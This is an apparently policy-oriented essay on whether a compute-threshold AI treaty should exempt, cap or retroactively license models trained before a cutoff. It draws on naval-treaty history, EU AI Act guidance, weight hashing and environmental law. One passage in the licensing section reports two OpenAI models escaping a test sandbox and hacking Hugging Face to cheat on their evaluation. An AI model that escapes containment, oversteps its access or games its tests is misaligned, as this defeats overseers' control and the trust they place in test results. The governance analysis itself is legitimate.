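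The Japanese delegation insisted that the Mutsu was complete. The navy had commissioned it on October 24, nineteen days before the conference opened, and it had a crew. The Americans and the British replied that it was still being fitted out. Both descriptions could be true, because a navy can commission a ship while work on it continues. Nobody had agreed beforehand whether a ship counted as complete when it was commissioned or when that work ended.

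The Mutsu carried eight 16-inch guns, the largest on any battleship of the time. Only two other completed ships had guns of that size, Japan's Nagato and the American Maryland. Keeping the Mutsu would have given Japan two of the three most heavily armed battleships in the world. The ship was also popular in Japan, where schoolchildren had donated money towards it, so the delegation could hardly return having agreed to scrap it.

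In December the three powers agreed on a bargain that they wrote into the treaty signed on February 6, 1922. Japan kept the Mutsu and gave up an older battleship, the Settsu. The United States could finish two ships under construction, the Colorado and the West Virginia, in return for disposing of the North Dakota and the Delaware. Britain could build two new battleships of up to 35,000 tons each, the Nelson and the Rodney, and would retire four older ones when the new ships were ready. The long-term limits on total tonnage rose from Hughes's proposed 500,000 to 525,000 for the United States and Britain, and from 300,000 to 315,000 for Japan. The United States could not finish the Colorado's sister ship Washington, which was about three-quarters complete, and the US Navy sank it as a target in 1924.

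So the conference settled the dispute over the Mutsu by allowing the other two navies four more modern battleships, without ever deciding whether the ship was complete. An AI treaty could lead to a similar trade. If State B claimed that a model of 4×10^26 FLOP was complete at the cutoff and State A doubted it, the easiest settlement might be to let State B keep the model and let State A finish its training run of 1.5×10^27 FLOP.

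The AI version would be worse in one respect. The naval powers retired old ships that still had fighting value in exchange for new ones, so the total number of ships fell. A state with a better AI model would lose little by deleting an outdated one.

The naval treaty avoided later quarrels by also naming the ships each power could keep. Negotiators could attach a similar list of models, identified by their weights, and argue over what belongs on it before anyone signs. The list would need a rule for deciding when a model has changed enough to count as a different one.

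### When a changed model becomes a new one

Companies keep changing their models after release, often under the same name. The Commission's 2025 guidelines contain the most developed rule on when a changed model counts as a new one, and the rule depends on who makes the change. The Commission treats a model's lifecycle as beginning with the large pre-training run. Anything the original developer later does to the model, whether before or after release, belongs to the same lifecycle and does not create a new model. The law firm Orrick summarises this position as "never a new model" in *EU Commission* (2025).

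Another company that modifies the model becomes responsible for it as a provider only if the change is significant. The Commission's indicator of a significant change is that the modification used more than a third of the computation that went into the original. If the company does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, it uses a third of the legal threshold instead. For models in the systemic-risk class, that is a third of 10^25 FLOP.

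State A's model took 5×10^26 FLOP. Under the one-third test, another company could train it further with up to 1.67×10^26 FLOP and it would still legally be the same model. That is almost 17 times the treaty's threshold for a new run, and more than State B used for its entire model. State A's developer could use any amount. If State A kept the original figure secret, the other company's limit would be 3.3×10^24 FLOP, about one-fiftieth as much.

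The same test allows 3.3×10^25 FLOP for State B's model and only 4×10^24 for one trained with 1.2×10^25. The Commission chose a relative measure to treat large and small models equally, because training on a given amount of data takes more computation in a larger model. But the drafters of a treaty meant to restrain the most capable models have no reason to give those models the largest allowance.

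There is also no provision for adding up successive modifications. Three rounds of 1.5×10^26 FLOP each would all pass the test for State A's model, although they total 90 per cent of the original training compute.

These results fit the purpose of the Commission's guidelines, which is to settle who must document a model and manage its risks. A broad definition of "the same model" makes those rules strict, because the developer's duties continue through every update. The same definition would make a treaty that exempts existing models lenient, since updated versions would keep the exemption. The EU's transitional rule already works this way, because the longer deadline for older models covers their whole lifecycle.

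The European Commission's *General FAQ* still gave the one-third figure in April 2026, and described it as a high threshold that most fine-tuning would not reach. The guidelines are not legally binding, and the Commission says it may change its approach as developers spend more on modifications. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) cites an internal note in reporting that the Commission made reviewing the computation threshold one of its priorities for the year. If the 10^25 figure changes, so does the fallback limit for companies that cannot estimate the original computation.

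California's legislature chose a fixed amount of compute to decide when a fine-tuned model becomes a new one. As *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* explains, under Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, fine-tuning a covered model with more than 3×10^25 FLOP would have produced a distinct model, and using less would have produced only a "derivative". That amount is 6 per cent of the compute used to train State A's model and 30 per cent of that used to train State B's. Scher and colleagues don't need to decide whether a modified model is new, because they count any further training of an older model as post-training and cap it.

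The simplest solution for a treaty is to exempt a particular set of weights but nothing later made from them. Further training then needs its own permission, whoever does it, and negotiators can set a cumulative limit on that training, counted from the registered version. A definition borrowed from EU law would give State A's developer an unlimited right to continue training.

### How many models would qualify

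The length of the list depends mainly on the threshold. Scher and colleagues used 10^24 FLOP in their mid-2025 count. For higher thresholds, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) reports about 30 publicly available models above 10^25 FLOP and two above 10^26 as of April 2025. To forecast later counts, Kumar and Manning projected the world's total AI computation, divided it between training and other uses, and spread the training share over models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. Their median forecast for the end of 2028 is 165 models above 10^25 FLOP and 81 above 10^26.

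Epoch AI's named list contains 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP, and another 22 that Epoch AI believes are below that threshold but cannot be sure about. The list was still online in November 2026, but its newest entries date from mid-2025. It omits xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI elsewhere calls the largest known training run, at about 5×10^26 FLOP, the same amount of compute as State A's model. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) is a better guide to the present. It projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with roughly 10 in its low scenario and 80 in its high scenario.

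Nobody seems to have published a comparable recent figure for the lower thresholds. Kumar and Manning's median implies that the number of models above 10^25 grows by about 60 per cent a year, which gives around 65 at the end of 2026. The same growth rate since mid-2025 would double the count above 10^24 by then. Both extrapolations are rough, and the one for 10^24 is weaker because it uses the growth rate of larger models.

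| Threshold (FLOP) | 2025 | End of 2026 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 50–100 (Scher and colleagues) | 100–200, extrapolated | No forecast |
| 10^25 | 33, and 22 uncertain (Epoch AI) | About 65, extrapolated | 103–306 (Kumar and Manning) |
| 10^26 | 2 (Kumar and Manning) | 10–80 (Epoch AI) | 45–148 (Kumar and Manning) |

All these counts are probably too low for a treaty. They leave out unannounced models, and the forecasts rest on a database of "notable" models, which misses many smaller ones. Of at least 324 models that Epoch AI thought likely to be above 10^23 FLOP, only 156 qualified as notable. The counts also depend on whether post-trained versions count as separate models. Epoch AI's projection treats DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model, because the developer made R1 by post-training V3. A treaty that counted every post-trained version separately would have a far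 longer list.

Outsiders often cannot tell whether a model is above or below a compute threshold. Epoch AI rates only nine of its 33 estimates as high-precision. It infers many of the others from test scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when Epoch tried it on models whose training compute was known. In that trial, it put the Chinese model Qwen-2.5 72B at 1.5×10^25 FLOP, when the true figure was 7.9×10^24. Six models on Epoch's list are between 1.0 and 1.2×10^25 FLOP, so correcting a modest error could drop them below a 10^25 threshold. Inflection-2, whose developer reported 1.0×10^25, might qualify if the treaty says "at least 10^25" but not if it says "above 10^25".

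If the threshold were 10^26, State B would have the same problem. It might well argue for a higher estimate, because a model above the threshold gets a recognised status, or for a lower one, because a model below it is not subject to the treaty's restrictions. Only the developer's own records can settle which estimate is right.

### Proving that a model predates the cutoff

A state that claims an exemption has to show that the weights existed by the cutoff date and that the declared amount of training produced them. Different records support each part of the claim.

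A state can show that a model existed by a certain date by depositing a hash of its weights file on that date. A hash function turns the file into a short string, 64 characters in the common SHA-256 standard. Anyone who hashes the same file gets the same string, but changing even one weight produces a different string. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash or to recover the weights from it, so the state can deposit the hash without revealing its model. Hashing a model with two trillion 16-bit weights, which fill four terabytes, takes a little over an hour on a server that processes a gigabyte per second.

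The treaty body could keep the deposits in a sealed register, with the declared training computation beside each hash. Publishing a single hash of the whole register on the closing day would expose any later addition or substitution. If someone challenged State A's model years later, inspectors could visit the developer, calculate the hash of the weights there and compare it with the entry, so the weights would never have to leave the building.

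Developers often store a model's weights in a shorter format to make it cheaper to run, and the converted file no longer matches the registered hash. To show that the converted model came from the registered one, the developer would need to keep the registered file and repeat the conversion in front of inspectors, which takes little compute compared with training.

The register also conflicts with a backdated cutoff, because developers who learn of the date after it has passed cannot deposit fingerprints in time. If the governments allow two weeks for deposits after the announcement, a cluster of 12,000 H100s can perform 1.4×10^25 FLOP in that time, enough to train a new model above the threshold. A three-day window would limit the same cluster to 3×10^24 FLOP.

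States could also open the register years before they agree on a treaty, as a confidence-building measure, and deposit new fingerprints every month. Negotiators could then choose a past date already covered by deposits. States might see little reason to take part at first, when no exemption would be on offer, but a deposit costs and reveals almost nothing.

A hash says nothing about how the weights came about. For that, inspectors need training logs, which record the chips in use, the duration, the data and the model's progress. The Commission's guidelines describe two ways to calculate the computation, and an inspector can compare the results. The hardware method multiplies the number of chips (N), the time in seconds (L), each chip's peak speed (H) and the average share of that speed actually achieved (U):

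C = N × L × H × U

Suppose State A's logs show 50,000 H100s running for 117 days at half their 8-bit peak of 1.98×10^15 FLOP/s. That comes to 5×10^26 FLOP. The usual estimate of six FLOP per weight per training token also gives about 5×10^26 for a model with two trillion weights trained on 42 trillion tokens. This agreement does not prove the logs are genuine, but they must also be consistent with purchase records, electricity bills and the model's visible size.

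The technical report *Thomson* (2026) shows what such records look like when a developer follows the EU method. It breaks down the training by stage, including a step as small as 16 chips running for 10,674 seconds. The total for its large model is 4.6×10^23 FLOP. If the chips had run at peak speed throughout, the total would have been 7.1×10^23 FLOP, so an inspector who distrusted the declared efficiency could still place the model well below 10^25.

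The Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30 per cent, which does not matter for State A but does for a model reported at 1.2×10^25. It also counts operations at every precision equally and includes the computation used to generate private synthetic training data, even data the developer discarded. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that there is no agreed standard for counting training compute and that most published estimates include only the final pre-training run. A treaty body would have to recalculate many older figures using one method before it could compare them.

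Partial reruns test whether the logs describe the training that produced the weights. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips regularly record fingerprints of the weights they are training, and that the developer keep the data, code and checkpoints. An inspector could then rerun the declared training from one checkpoint and check whether the result matches the next. The match need not be exact, because chips may add numbers in a different order and round them differently.

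Rerunning a small random sample of a training run can expose a large false declaration. Suppose State A divides its run into 1,000 segments and a tenth of them are false. An inspector who reruns 30 segments chosen at random has about a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false segment. Rerunning them would take 1.5×10^25 FLOP, or fifteen days on 12,000 H100s. This exceeds the treaty's compute limit for a new model, so the treaty would need an exception for audits.

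Later proposals adopt parts of Shavit's scheme. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals and find that four include cryptographic proof of training and three include rerunning declared workloads. Two from 2025, by Baker and colleagues and by Scher and Thiergart, include both. All of this work mainly concerns future training in facilities that inspectors already monitor. The chips that trained an older model did not make the recordings Shavit's scheme relies on, so inspectors have only what the developer chose to keep.

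Rerunning the training also cannot show when a model was trained, because the same data and code produce the same weights in 2027 as in 2029. A state needs both the audit to show that the declared amount of training produced the final weights and the fingerprint to show that those weights existed by a particular day.

Notifications required by EU law are another kind of evidence. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed 10^25 FLOP, which can be before training starts, and must estimate the compute to two significant figures. This gives the Commission a dated record that the developer planned a run of a certain size, but the record doesn't identify the resulting weights.

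### What nobody can show without records

A model's weights do not record when they were trained, and the date on the file comes from a clock that the computer's owner controls. If a developer deposited no fingerprint and published nothing before the cutoff, inspectors cannot determine from the file when training ended.

A model that can describe an event of August 2029 without looking it up must have had some training after the event. But a model that does not know about the event is not necessarily older, because developers often train on data that ends months before the training run does.

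Missing checkpoints are harder to replace than missing paperwork. Each checkpoint of a large model can take up tens of terabytes, so developers have good reason to delete most of them. If none survive, an inspector would have to repeat the whole run, which for State A means another 5×10^26 FLOP and is impossible if the training data is gone too. In its guidelines, the Commission makes some allowance for older models whose developers lack information about the training data or cannot retrieve it without disproportionate effort. It asks those developers to disclose and justify the gap. That may be enough for a copyright summary, but it would not satisfy a rival government.

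A register also cannot show that it is complete. It can prove that State A had a certain model on a certain day, but not that State A had no others.

The age of open-weight models is the easiest to prove. Thousands of people may hold identical copies, and download sites often publish hashes and upload times, so State B could prove the age of an open model even if its developer had gone out of business. A closed model from a small company with poor records lacks this outside evidence, so the treaty has to specify who carries the burden of proof. If a state must prove its claim, it may lose a model that it trained lawfully before the threshold took effect, but if the challenger must disprove the claim, any undocumented model can qualify as old.

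It is probably better to put the burden of proof on the state claiming the exemption, because only that state could have kept the evidence. For this to be fair, the governments would have to publish the list of necessary records well before they choose a cutoff date. The leading developers probably keep most of these records already, but State C's developers, who are training their first large model, may not know that anyone will ask for them.

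## Exempting existing models outright

Under an outright exemption, a state that has proved a model's age may do whatever it likes with the model. State A could run any number of copies of its 5×10^26 FLOP model, sell access to them and continue training the weights, while no state could start a new run above 10^25 FLOP. Scher and colleagues want people to keep "current, safe AI applications", but they would cap further training, so their proposal is not an outright exemption.

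### The arguments for exemption

One argument for exemption is that it is fair to owners. State A's developer paid for its training run when no law forbade it, and expected to earn the money back over several years. A treaty that bans the model's use takes away that return.

Louis Kaplow, an economist and lawyer at Harvard, considers arguments of this kind circular. In *Transition Policy* (2003), he points out that people expect relief from a new law only where governments usually grant it, so their expectations cannot settle whether governments should grant it. Investors also know that laws change constantly, and AI developers had more warning than most. Scher and colleagues quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who put the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong" at 10 to 25 per cent. They also quote Sam Altman of OpenAI, who wrote in 2015 that superintelligence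 was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Executives who said such things in public could foresee that governments might act on them.

*On Optimal Legal Change, Past Behavior, and Grandfathering* (Shavell 2008) defends exemptions without relying on expectations. It argues that adjusting to a new rule costs money and adds only the benefits that compliance with the old rule did not already achieve. Suppose an old filter removes 80 of a factory's 100 units of pollution, and a new rule requires a filter that removes 90. Installing the better filter prevents 90 units of pollution at a new factory but only 10 more at an old one, for at least the same money. It may therefore be better to let the old factory keep its filter. This reasoning applies poorly to AI, because a developer that trained its model under no safety rule has no earlier compliance to count. It works better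 for a model that already meets duties like those in the EU's AI Act, if a treaty would add little to them.

In negotiations, the most influential argument will probably be that leading states would refuse to sign without an exemption. The law professors Eric Posner and David Weisbach make a general version of this argument about climate change. In *Response to Simon Caney on feasibility and climate change justice*, Posner restates their claim that a treaty is feasible only if every state considers itself better off with it than with no treaty. Simon Caney, a political philosopher, agrees that countries must be willing to join a treaty but rejects that test.

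Even if the test is right, it supports an exemption less than it seems to. State A would have to weigh losing its model against a world in which everyone keeps training larger ones. If its government shared Scher and colleagues' fear of extinction, it would rather lose the model than the treaty, and its threat to stay out would be a bluff. An exemption is necessary only if the leader fears losing its advantage more than the race. The test also applies to State C, which has to gain from the treaty too. Scher and colleagues write that negotiators must accommodate the strategic interests of the United States and China, yet they acknowledge that their own terms would give up the American lead.

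Giving in to a real threat to stay out of the treaty may be wise, but that does not make the outcome fair. Knight (2012), in *What is grandfathering?*, compares such a deal to protection money, which a shopkeeper may be right to pay even though the extortion is unjustified.

Users have a more sympathetic claim, because companies and public services build their work around particular models and individuals get used to them. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT, but so many people complained that it restored the model for paying subscribers within days.

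Still, companies regularly retire models for commercial reasons, and their customers adapt. Many users could eventually get the quality of service they need from a model below the threshold. Their dependence is a good reason to give them time to switch, but it does not justify letting State A's developer train the model further, since nobody can depend on abilities the model does not yet have.

Two open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1 at about 4×10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5×10^24, are above the limit that Scher and colleagues propose. A ban on possessing them would make everyone with a copy a lawbreaker, and the police would find very few of those people.

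But governments could prevent much of the use of open-weight models without finding every copy. If a model has two trillion weights in 16-bit form, the weights alone fill the memory of 50 H100 chips. Only companies and well-equipped institutions can run such a model, and inspectors can visit them. Enforcement gets harder as the threshold falls, because smaller models need fewer chips. Gpt-oss-120B fits on one. The difficulty of controlling copies is no reason to exempt closed models, whose owners can switch them off. Exempting only open-weight models would encourage developers to publish their best weights just before the cutoff date, which would put those models permanently beyond control.

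### Whether the law requires an exemption

Developers may argue that a treaty cannot apply to models trained before it took effect. Article 28 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties contains a presumption against retroactivity. Unless the parties intend otherwise, a treaty does not bind a state in relation to acts that took place, or situations that ended, before it entered into force for that state.

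This means that State A did not breach the treaty by training its model before 2028, but it does not give State A a right to keep using the model. Running the model in 2031 is a new act, and holding the weights is a continuing situation. The International Law Commission, the United Nations body that prepared the draft of the Vienna Convention, explained in its 1966 commentary that a treaty can apply to matters that exist while it is in force, even if they began earlier.

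The UN Human Rights Committee followed similar reasoning in 1981 in the case of Sandra Lovelace, a Maliseet woman from Canada. Lovelace had lost her legal status as an Indian in 1970 when she married a man without that status. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights bound Canada only from 1976, so the Committee did not rule on the original loss. It found a breach because Canadian law still denied her the right to live on her reserve. Governments can also agree to go further. The Chemical Weapons Convention obliges its parties to destroy stockpiles they built up before joining.

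International law therefore leaves the choice to the negotiators. Article 28 applies separately to each state, so if State C trained a large model in 2033 and joined the treaty in 2034, the training would not be a breach. With a single calendar date for all states, the treaty could still treat such a model as new.

Owners might do better in national courts, where they could claim compensation. The US Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes, but the Supreme Court has allowed severe restrictions on lawfully acquired goods without compensation. In *Andrus v. Allard* (1979), traders in Native American artefacts challenged a ban on selling eagle feathers, which covered feathers collected before the law protected the birds. The Court held that the government owed the traders nothing, partly because they could still keep, transport and give away their goods. On that reasoning,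 a government might not have to compensate State A's developer for a ban on selling access, but might have to if it ordered the developer to delete the weights. Foreign investors can also bring claims under investment treaties, though they often lose when they challenge public health measures. In 2016 a tribunal rejected Philip Morris's claim against Uruguay over the country's cigarette packaging rules. Compensation would make a treaty more expensive, but a government that can afford it could pay owners instead of exempting their models.

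### Emission rights and the right to keep a model

Philosophers have discussed grandfathering mainly in connection with climate change. If countries agree to limit greenhouse gases, those that emitted most in the past may ask for larger allowances. Caney wrote in 2009 that he knew of no moral or political philosopher who defended this. According to *Moderate Emissions Grandfathering* (Knight 2013), Caney takes grandfathering to mean that an emitter's fair share depends on its past share, and that the emitter receives its allowances free. Applied worldwide, such a rule would deny poor countries the development required to meet basic needs. The paper quotes Caney as writing that grandfathering "seems perverse" and that justice offers almost no grounds for it.

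On Caney's view, training a powerful model first does not by itself entitle State A to keep it. One could add that State A has already used the model for several years, which is a reason for it to make way for others.

In *A Lockean Defense of Grandfathering Emission Rights* (2011), Luc Bovens took up Caney's challenge with an argument from the seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke. Locke held that people can come to own unclaimed land by working it, provided they leave enough equally good land for others and let nothing go to waste. Bovens imagines settlers who fence off plots of different sizes under these conditions. When nobody can take more land without harming someone, the settlers close the commons, but they have no duty to make all the farms equal. Bovens treats the atmosphere's capacity to absorb greenhouse gases like this land. The first steam engines used a little of that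 capacity and harmed nobody, so the countries that built them acquired some claim to continue using it.

Bovens does not think the claim lasts forever. The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick had discussed a well that still holds water after all the others run dry. Nozick thought the owner could not charge a monopoly price if the well had survived by luck, but perhaps could if it had survived through good care. Bovens concludes that owners can lose a right when keeping it would do others serious harm, and that heirs benefit less and less from an ancestor's good management. The strength of the claim also depends on what excluded people lose. If a crowded lake is closed to new boats, latecomers lose a hobby, but fixed emission quotas would have kept poor countries from industrialising. Bovens therefore favours quotas that start out unequal and steadily converge, with rich countries helping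 to pay for the change.

For AI, the scarce resource might be the amount of risk from powerful models that the world can tolerate. The first developers to train above 10^25 FLOP left others free to do the same, so on Bovens's reasoning they probably have a claim. But Bovens counts use as innocent only until the harm began, even if nobody had noticed it yet. If models of 10^26 FLOP were already adding too much risk, State A's claim covers a smaller, older model, not its best one, and nobody knows at what size the risk became too great. A developer that kept its model in storage would also have a weaker claim than one that used it, because of Locke's rule against waste. State C will say that losing access to the largest models is more like missing out on industry than on boating. If it is right, Bovens's argument supports only a temporary exemption, with help for those left out.

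Knight objects to Bovens's starting point, the right to take unclaimed land. This right looks fair because everyone has it, but people born later find nothing left to take, and State C's developers are in that position. Meyer and Sanklecha also reject the Lockean argument in *A Luck-Based Moral Defense of Grandfathering* (2017), but they defend grandfathering on other grounds.

Knight's own defence is that large cuts are hard on people who have built their jobs and habits around high emissions. Suppose two equally rich countries, High and Low, emit 10 tonnes and 5 tonnes, and together they must come down to 10. Equal shares would put the entire cut on High, so Knight would allow High 6 tonnes and Low 4. Under this "moderate" grandfathering, past emissions are one reason for a larger share, but stronger reasons, such as the needs of poor countries, can outweigh it. The closest real case Knight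 gives is Australia and Germany. An equal limit of 6 tonnes a head would require cuts of 67 per cent and 33 per cent respectively. Knight suggests 8 tonnes for Australia and 4 for Germany, which works out at a cut of about 56 per cent for each.

The political philosopher Axel Gosseries would refuse compensation to people who should have seen that the old arrangement was obviously illegitimate. For example, he thinks men cannot claim compensation from women when workplace discrimination ends. Knight replies that ordinary people in high-emitting countries, unlike slave owners, do not face daily and undeniable proof that they are doing wrong.

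For AI, Knight's argument favours the people who would bear the burden of switching. They include the users of State A's model, who may not have known it was dangerous. Its developer has a weaker case, since the industry's own leaders gave the warnings. The claim lasts only as long as switching remains a burden, and it does not grow in proportion to the computation used in training. Knight also doubts that a single base year can matter morally, because nothing important separates what happened 364 days ago from what happened 365 days ago. The same is true of a cutoff date. Negotiators need one for practical reasons, but a less favourable exemption would reduce the unfairness between two similar models finished a day apart.

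The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Climate Justice* presents a more basic objection to sharing out emissions. People need energy and food, and emissions matter to them only as a by-product. State C's citizens likewise need what a powerful model can do for them, so State A could answer part of their complaint by selling them access on equal terms. Their security concern would remain, because State A could cut off access at any time.

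### How an expected exemption changes investment

In *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions*, Kaplow (1986) argued that the risk of legal change resembles other business risks, and that markets usually handle it better than government relief does. Kaplow's 2003 article illustrates the point with floods. If the government pays for flood damage, owners keep the profits from building on a flood plain but pass on the losses, so they build too much there. Without relief, they would build less, or buy insurance at a price that reflects the danger.

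An AI developer faces a similar choice. Suppose, for illustration, that a model costs $1 billion to train and would bring in $1.5 billion, but the developer sees a 40 per cent chance that governments will ban such models before it earns anything. If the ban would cover existing models, the expected revenue is only $900 million, and the developer does not train the model. If the developer expects an exemption, it can ignore the possibility of a ban and go ahead. An expected exemption therefore weakens the incentive to foresee regulation, and the developer stops worrying about a ban on the models that governments are most likely to find dangerous. It may also hurry to finish more of them before the cutoff date.

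Kaplow adds that changes in the law produce gains as well as losses, and that governments should usually treat the two alike. A ban on new models would protect State A's developer from future competitors. With an outright exemption, the developer would avoid a loss and also receive a windfall, which governments could reasonably tax.

Kaplow accepts that the argument assumes the new rule is a good one. If a ban is a mistake, fear of it does damage before it takes effect, and an exemption limits that damage. Anyone who doubts that training compute is a good measure of danger therefore has some reason to favour exemption.

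Developers may also be unable to foresee a ban or insure against it. Kaplow acknowledges that insurance markets can fail, but notes that large companies with many shareholders have little need of insurance. That describes most companies that can afford a 10^26 FLOP training run, but not every start-up that builds a product on one model. Masur and Nash (2010) write in *The Institutional Dynamics of Transition Relief* that legal scholars now accept that relief may sometimes be appropriate, but have largely neglected who should decide. In an AI treaty, the choice might be between the negotiators, whose national companies stand to gain, and a technical body that the treaty creates.

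Kaplow argues that people come to expect relief from a government that keeps granting it, whatever the government promised. This answers the argument that a one-off exemption cannot distort decisions developers have already made. Under an AI treaty, the issue would come up again every time regulators lowered the threshold. If models above 10^25 FLOP were exempted in the first round, developers of models just below that line would expect the same when the threshold fell to 10^24.

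### Old chemicals and old power plants

Two American environmental laws show the effects exemptions can have over decades. When the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began reviewing chemicals in 1979 under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, about 62,000 were already in commerce. Companies could keep selling them without a review, while anyone planning to make a new chemical had to notify the agency 90 days in advance. Scientists had studied some of the 62,000, but the Act did not require companies to show that any of them were safe.

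The EPA could order tests, but only after finding that a chemical might pose an unreasonable risk or that companies produced it in large amounts with substantial exposure. It often needed the test results to establish the risk. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in 2005 that the EPA had required tests on fewer than 200 of the 62,000 chemicals and had restricted only five chemicals or groups of chemicals. A federal court struck down most of one of those restrictions, a ban on asbestos, in 1991.

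Congress did not overhaul the system until 2016. The EPA must now prioritize existing chemicals and keep at least 20 high-priority evaluations in progress, each of which takes about three years. In 2019 the agency counted 40,655 chemicals in active use. At the minimum pace it would need about 6,000 years to evaluate them all, although it can set aside those that pose little risk.

The old law was not very strict about new chemicals either, since a company could notify the EPA of one without testing it. This makes it hard to tell how much harm the exemption itself caused. But a treaty that exempted existing models and let inspectors intervene only on proof of danger could leave the inspectors in the EPA's position. They would have far fewer cases to review than the EPA did, probably a few hundred models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, so the number of models is a weak reason to exempt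 them all.

Coal plants provide more direct evidence of how owners behave. The Clean Air Act of 1970 led to federal emission standards for new power plants, but left most regulation of existing ones to the states. In 1977 Congress added a permit programme, New Source Review, for new plants and for old ones whose owners made major changes. Legislators expected the old plants to close or lose their exemption before long.

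Nash and Richard Revesz argue in *Grandfathering and Environmental Regulation* (2007) that the system instead gave owners a reason to keep old plants running, because any replacement had to meet costly standards. Routine maintenance did not require a permit, so owners and regulators spent years in court arguing over which projects were routine. *Differential Environmental Regulation* (1993), a statistical study of 44 utilities by Nelson, Tietenberg and Donihue, found that the stricter treatment of new plants delayed the replacement of old ones, but found no statistically significant effect on emissions.

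In *Air Emissions and Electricity Generation at U.S. Power Plants* (2012), the GAO compared generating units that started operating in or before 1978 with newer ones. In 2010 the older units produced 45 per cent of the electricity from fossil fuels, but 75 per cent of the sulphur dioxide and 64 per cent of the nitrogen oxides. Per megawatt-hour, they released about 3.6 times as much sulphur dioxide and 2.1 times as much nitrogen oxides as the newer units.

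The exemption does not explain the whole difference. Coal accounted for 93 per cent of the older units' output, while many newer units burn natural gas, which contains very little sulphur. But even among coal units, about 26 per cent of the older ones had equipment to control sulphur dioxide, compared with 63 per cent of the newer ones.

An exemption matters for as long as the exempted model stays useful. A coal plant can run for fifty years, while developers often replace a leading AI model within a year or two. They do so by training better models, however, and the treaty would forbid them to use more computation for this than the threshold allows. State A's model could therefore stay useful for much longer than models do today, depending mainly on how fast developers improve smaller ones.

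An outright exemption would also be more generous than the one for coal plants. A plant's owner could lose the exemption by making major changes, at least in principle, but State A would keep its exemption however much it improved its model through post-training. Boilers and turbines also wear out eventually, while State A could copy the model's weights indefinitely at almost no cost.

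## Licensing existing models after the fact

None of the draft treaties sets out a procedure for licensing a model after it has been trained, but drug and AI regulators already use most of the steps such a review would need.

### Reviewing a model that people already use

The developer first submits a declaration, which should include the hash of the weights, the training compute, where the developer keeps copies, who can access them, which post-trained versions exist, how many people use them and what has gone wrong so far. Reviewers of an existing model can learn from months or years of actual use, whereas a company seeking permission for a new run can offer only a plan. However, the developer of an existing model may have deleted many of the records, while the regulator can require good record-keeping from the start of a new run. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends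 using training compute only as a filter, so it triggers a review of State A's model but has little bearing on the decision.

The regulator should also order the developer to stop deleting records. The European Union's 2026 amendments to its AI Act give a similar power to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the Act. The office can require a company to keep all documents the office needs to check compliance, but only for certain AI systems, such as those a company builds on its own general-purpose model.

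The next step is provisional permission, which lets an existing model run during the review. Most regulators would grant it rather than switch off a model that already has users. Delay then costs the developer nothing, whereas a developer that needs a licence before training loses money every week it waits. A company that expects to be refused a licence therefore has a reason to answer questions slowly. The treaty can counter this by making the permission lapse on a fixed date if the developer has not submitted a complete file. It should also forbid the developer to publish the weights during the review, because no later decision could reverse publication.

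Testers then look for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, breaking into computer systems or evading human control. A late review has its clearest advantage here, because testers can work on the finished weights. They should first remove the model's filters and fine-tune away its refusals, since a thief would do the same. If records of the training data are missing and nobody knows what it contained, testers can't tell whether the model solved a problem or memorised the answer. Testing methods are also immature. The European Commission expects outside evaluators to use inconsistent methods at first, and plans to take this into account when it enforces the Act.

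Testing can itself be dangerous. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke out of a secure test environment in July 2026. They reached the internet through a previously unknown software flaw and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, to cheat on their evaluation. An agency that tests the strongest models of several states would need better containment than OpenAI had.

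Reviewers next examine the safeguards around the model and the security of its weights. A developer can add most safeguards to a hosted model at any time, including filters on dangerous requests and checks on users' identity. Better security, however, does nothing about copies already stolen. A regulator that reviews a model before training can require the developer to secure the data centre before any weights exist. By the time of a late review, State A's four terabytes of weights may already have been stolen, since a ten-gigabit connection can copy them in under an hour. Access logs might reveal a theft, if the developer kept them. Under the AI Act, developers of the riskiest models must report serious incidents, and the Commission counts the theft of weights as one, even if the model copied itself out. A treaty could require developers to report any such theft since the model was trained.

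Finally, the agency licenses the model, with or without conditions, or orders the developer to withdraw it. If the agency refuses a planned run, the developer loses its preparations and perhaps a deposit on chips. If it refuses State A's model, the developer loses a finished product that cost about $280 million in chip rental to train, at two dollars per chip-hour, and its customers lose a service. The agency will therefore be under much more pressure to find conditions that let the model stay in use.

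It also matters whose agency decides. State A is very unlikely to give its model weights to testers from State B. Its own regulator would probably run the tests on the developer's premises while inspectors from the treaty body watched. Each leading state would then judge its own best model, and State C would have to trust the results.

### Europe's deadline for older models

The closest law in force is Article 111(3) of the EU's AI Act. Developers of new general-purpose models have had to meet the Act's requirements since August 2, 2025, but those whose models were on the EU market before then have until August 2, 2027. Both groups must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If the model is classified as posing systemic risk, they must also test it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft.

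These duties overlap a good deal with the review described above, but the Act does not create a licence. An older model stays on the market unless the Commission acts against it, and no official has to examine it first.

Read strictly, the Commission's guidelines excuse developers of older models with missing training data only from retraining a model or making it unlearn particular data. The same exemption applies if developers cannot undo what they did in the past. But developers must disclose such cases in the copyright policy and the data summary, so the Commission presumably accepts that some summaries will be incomplete.

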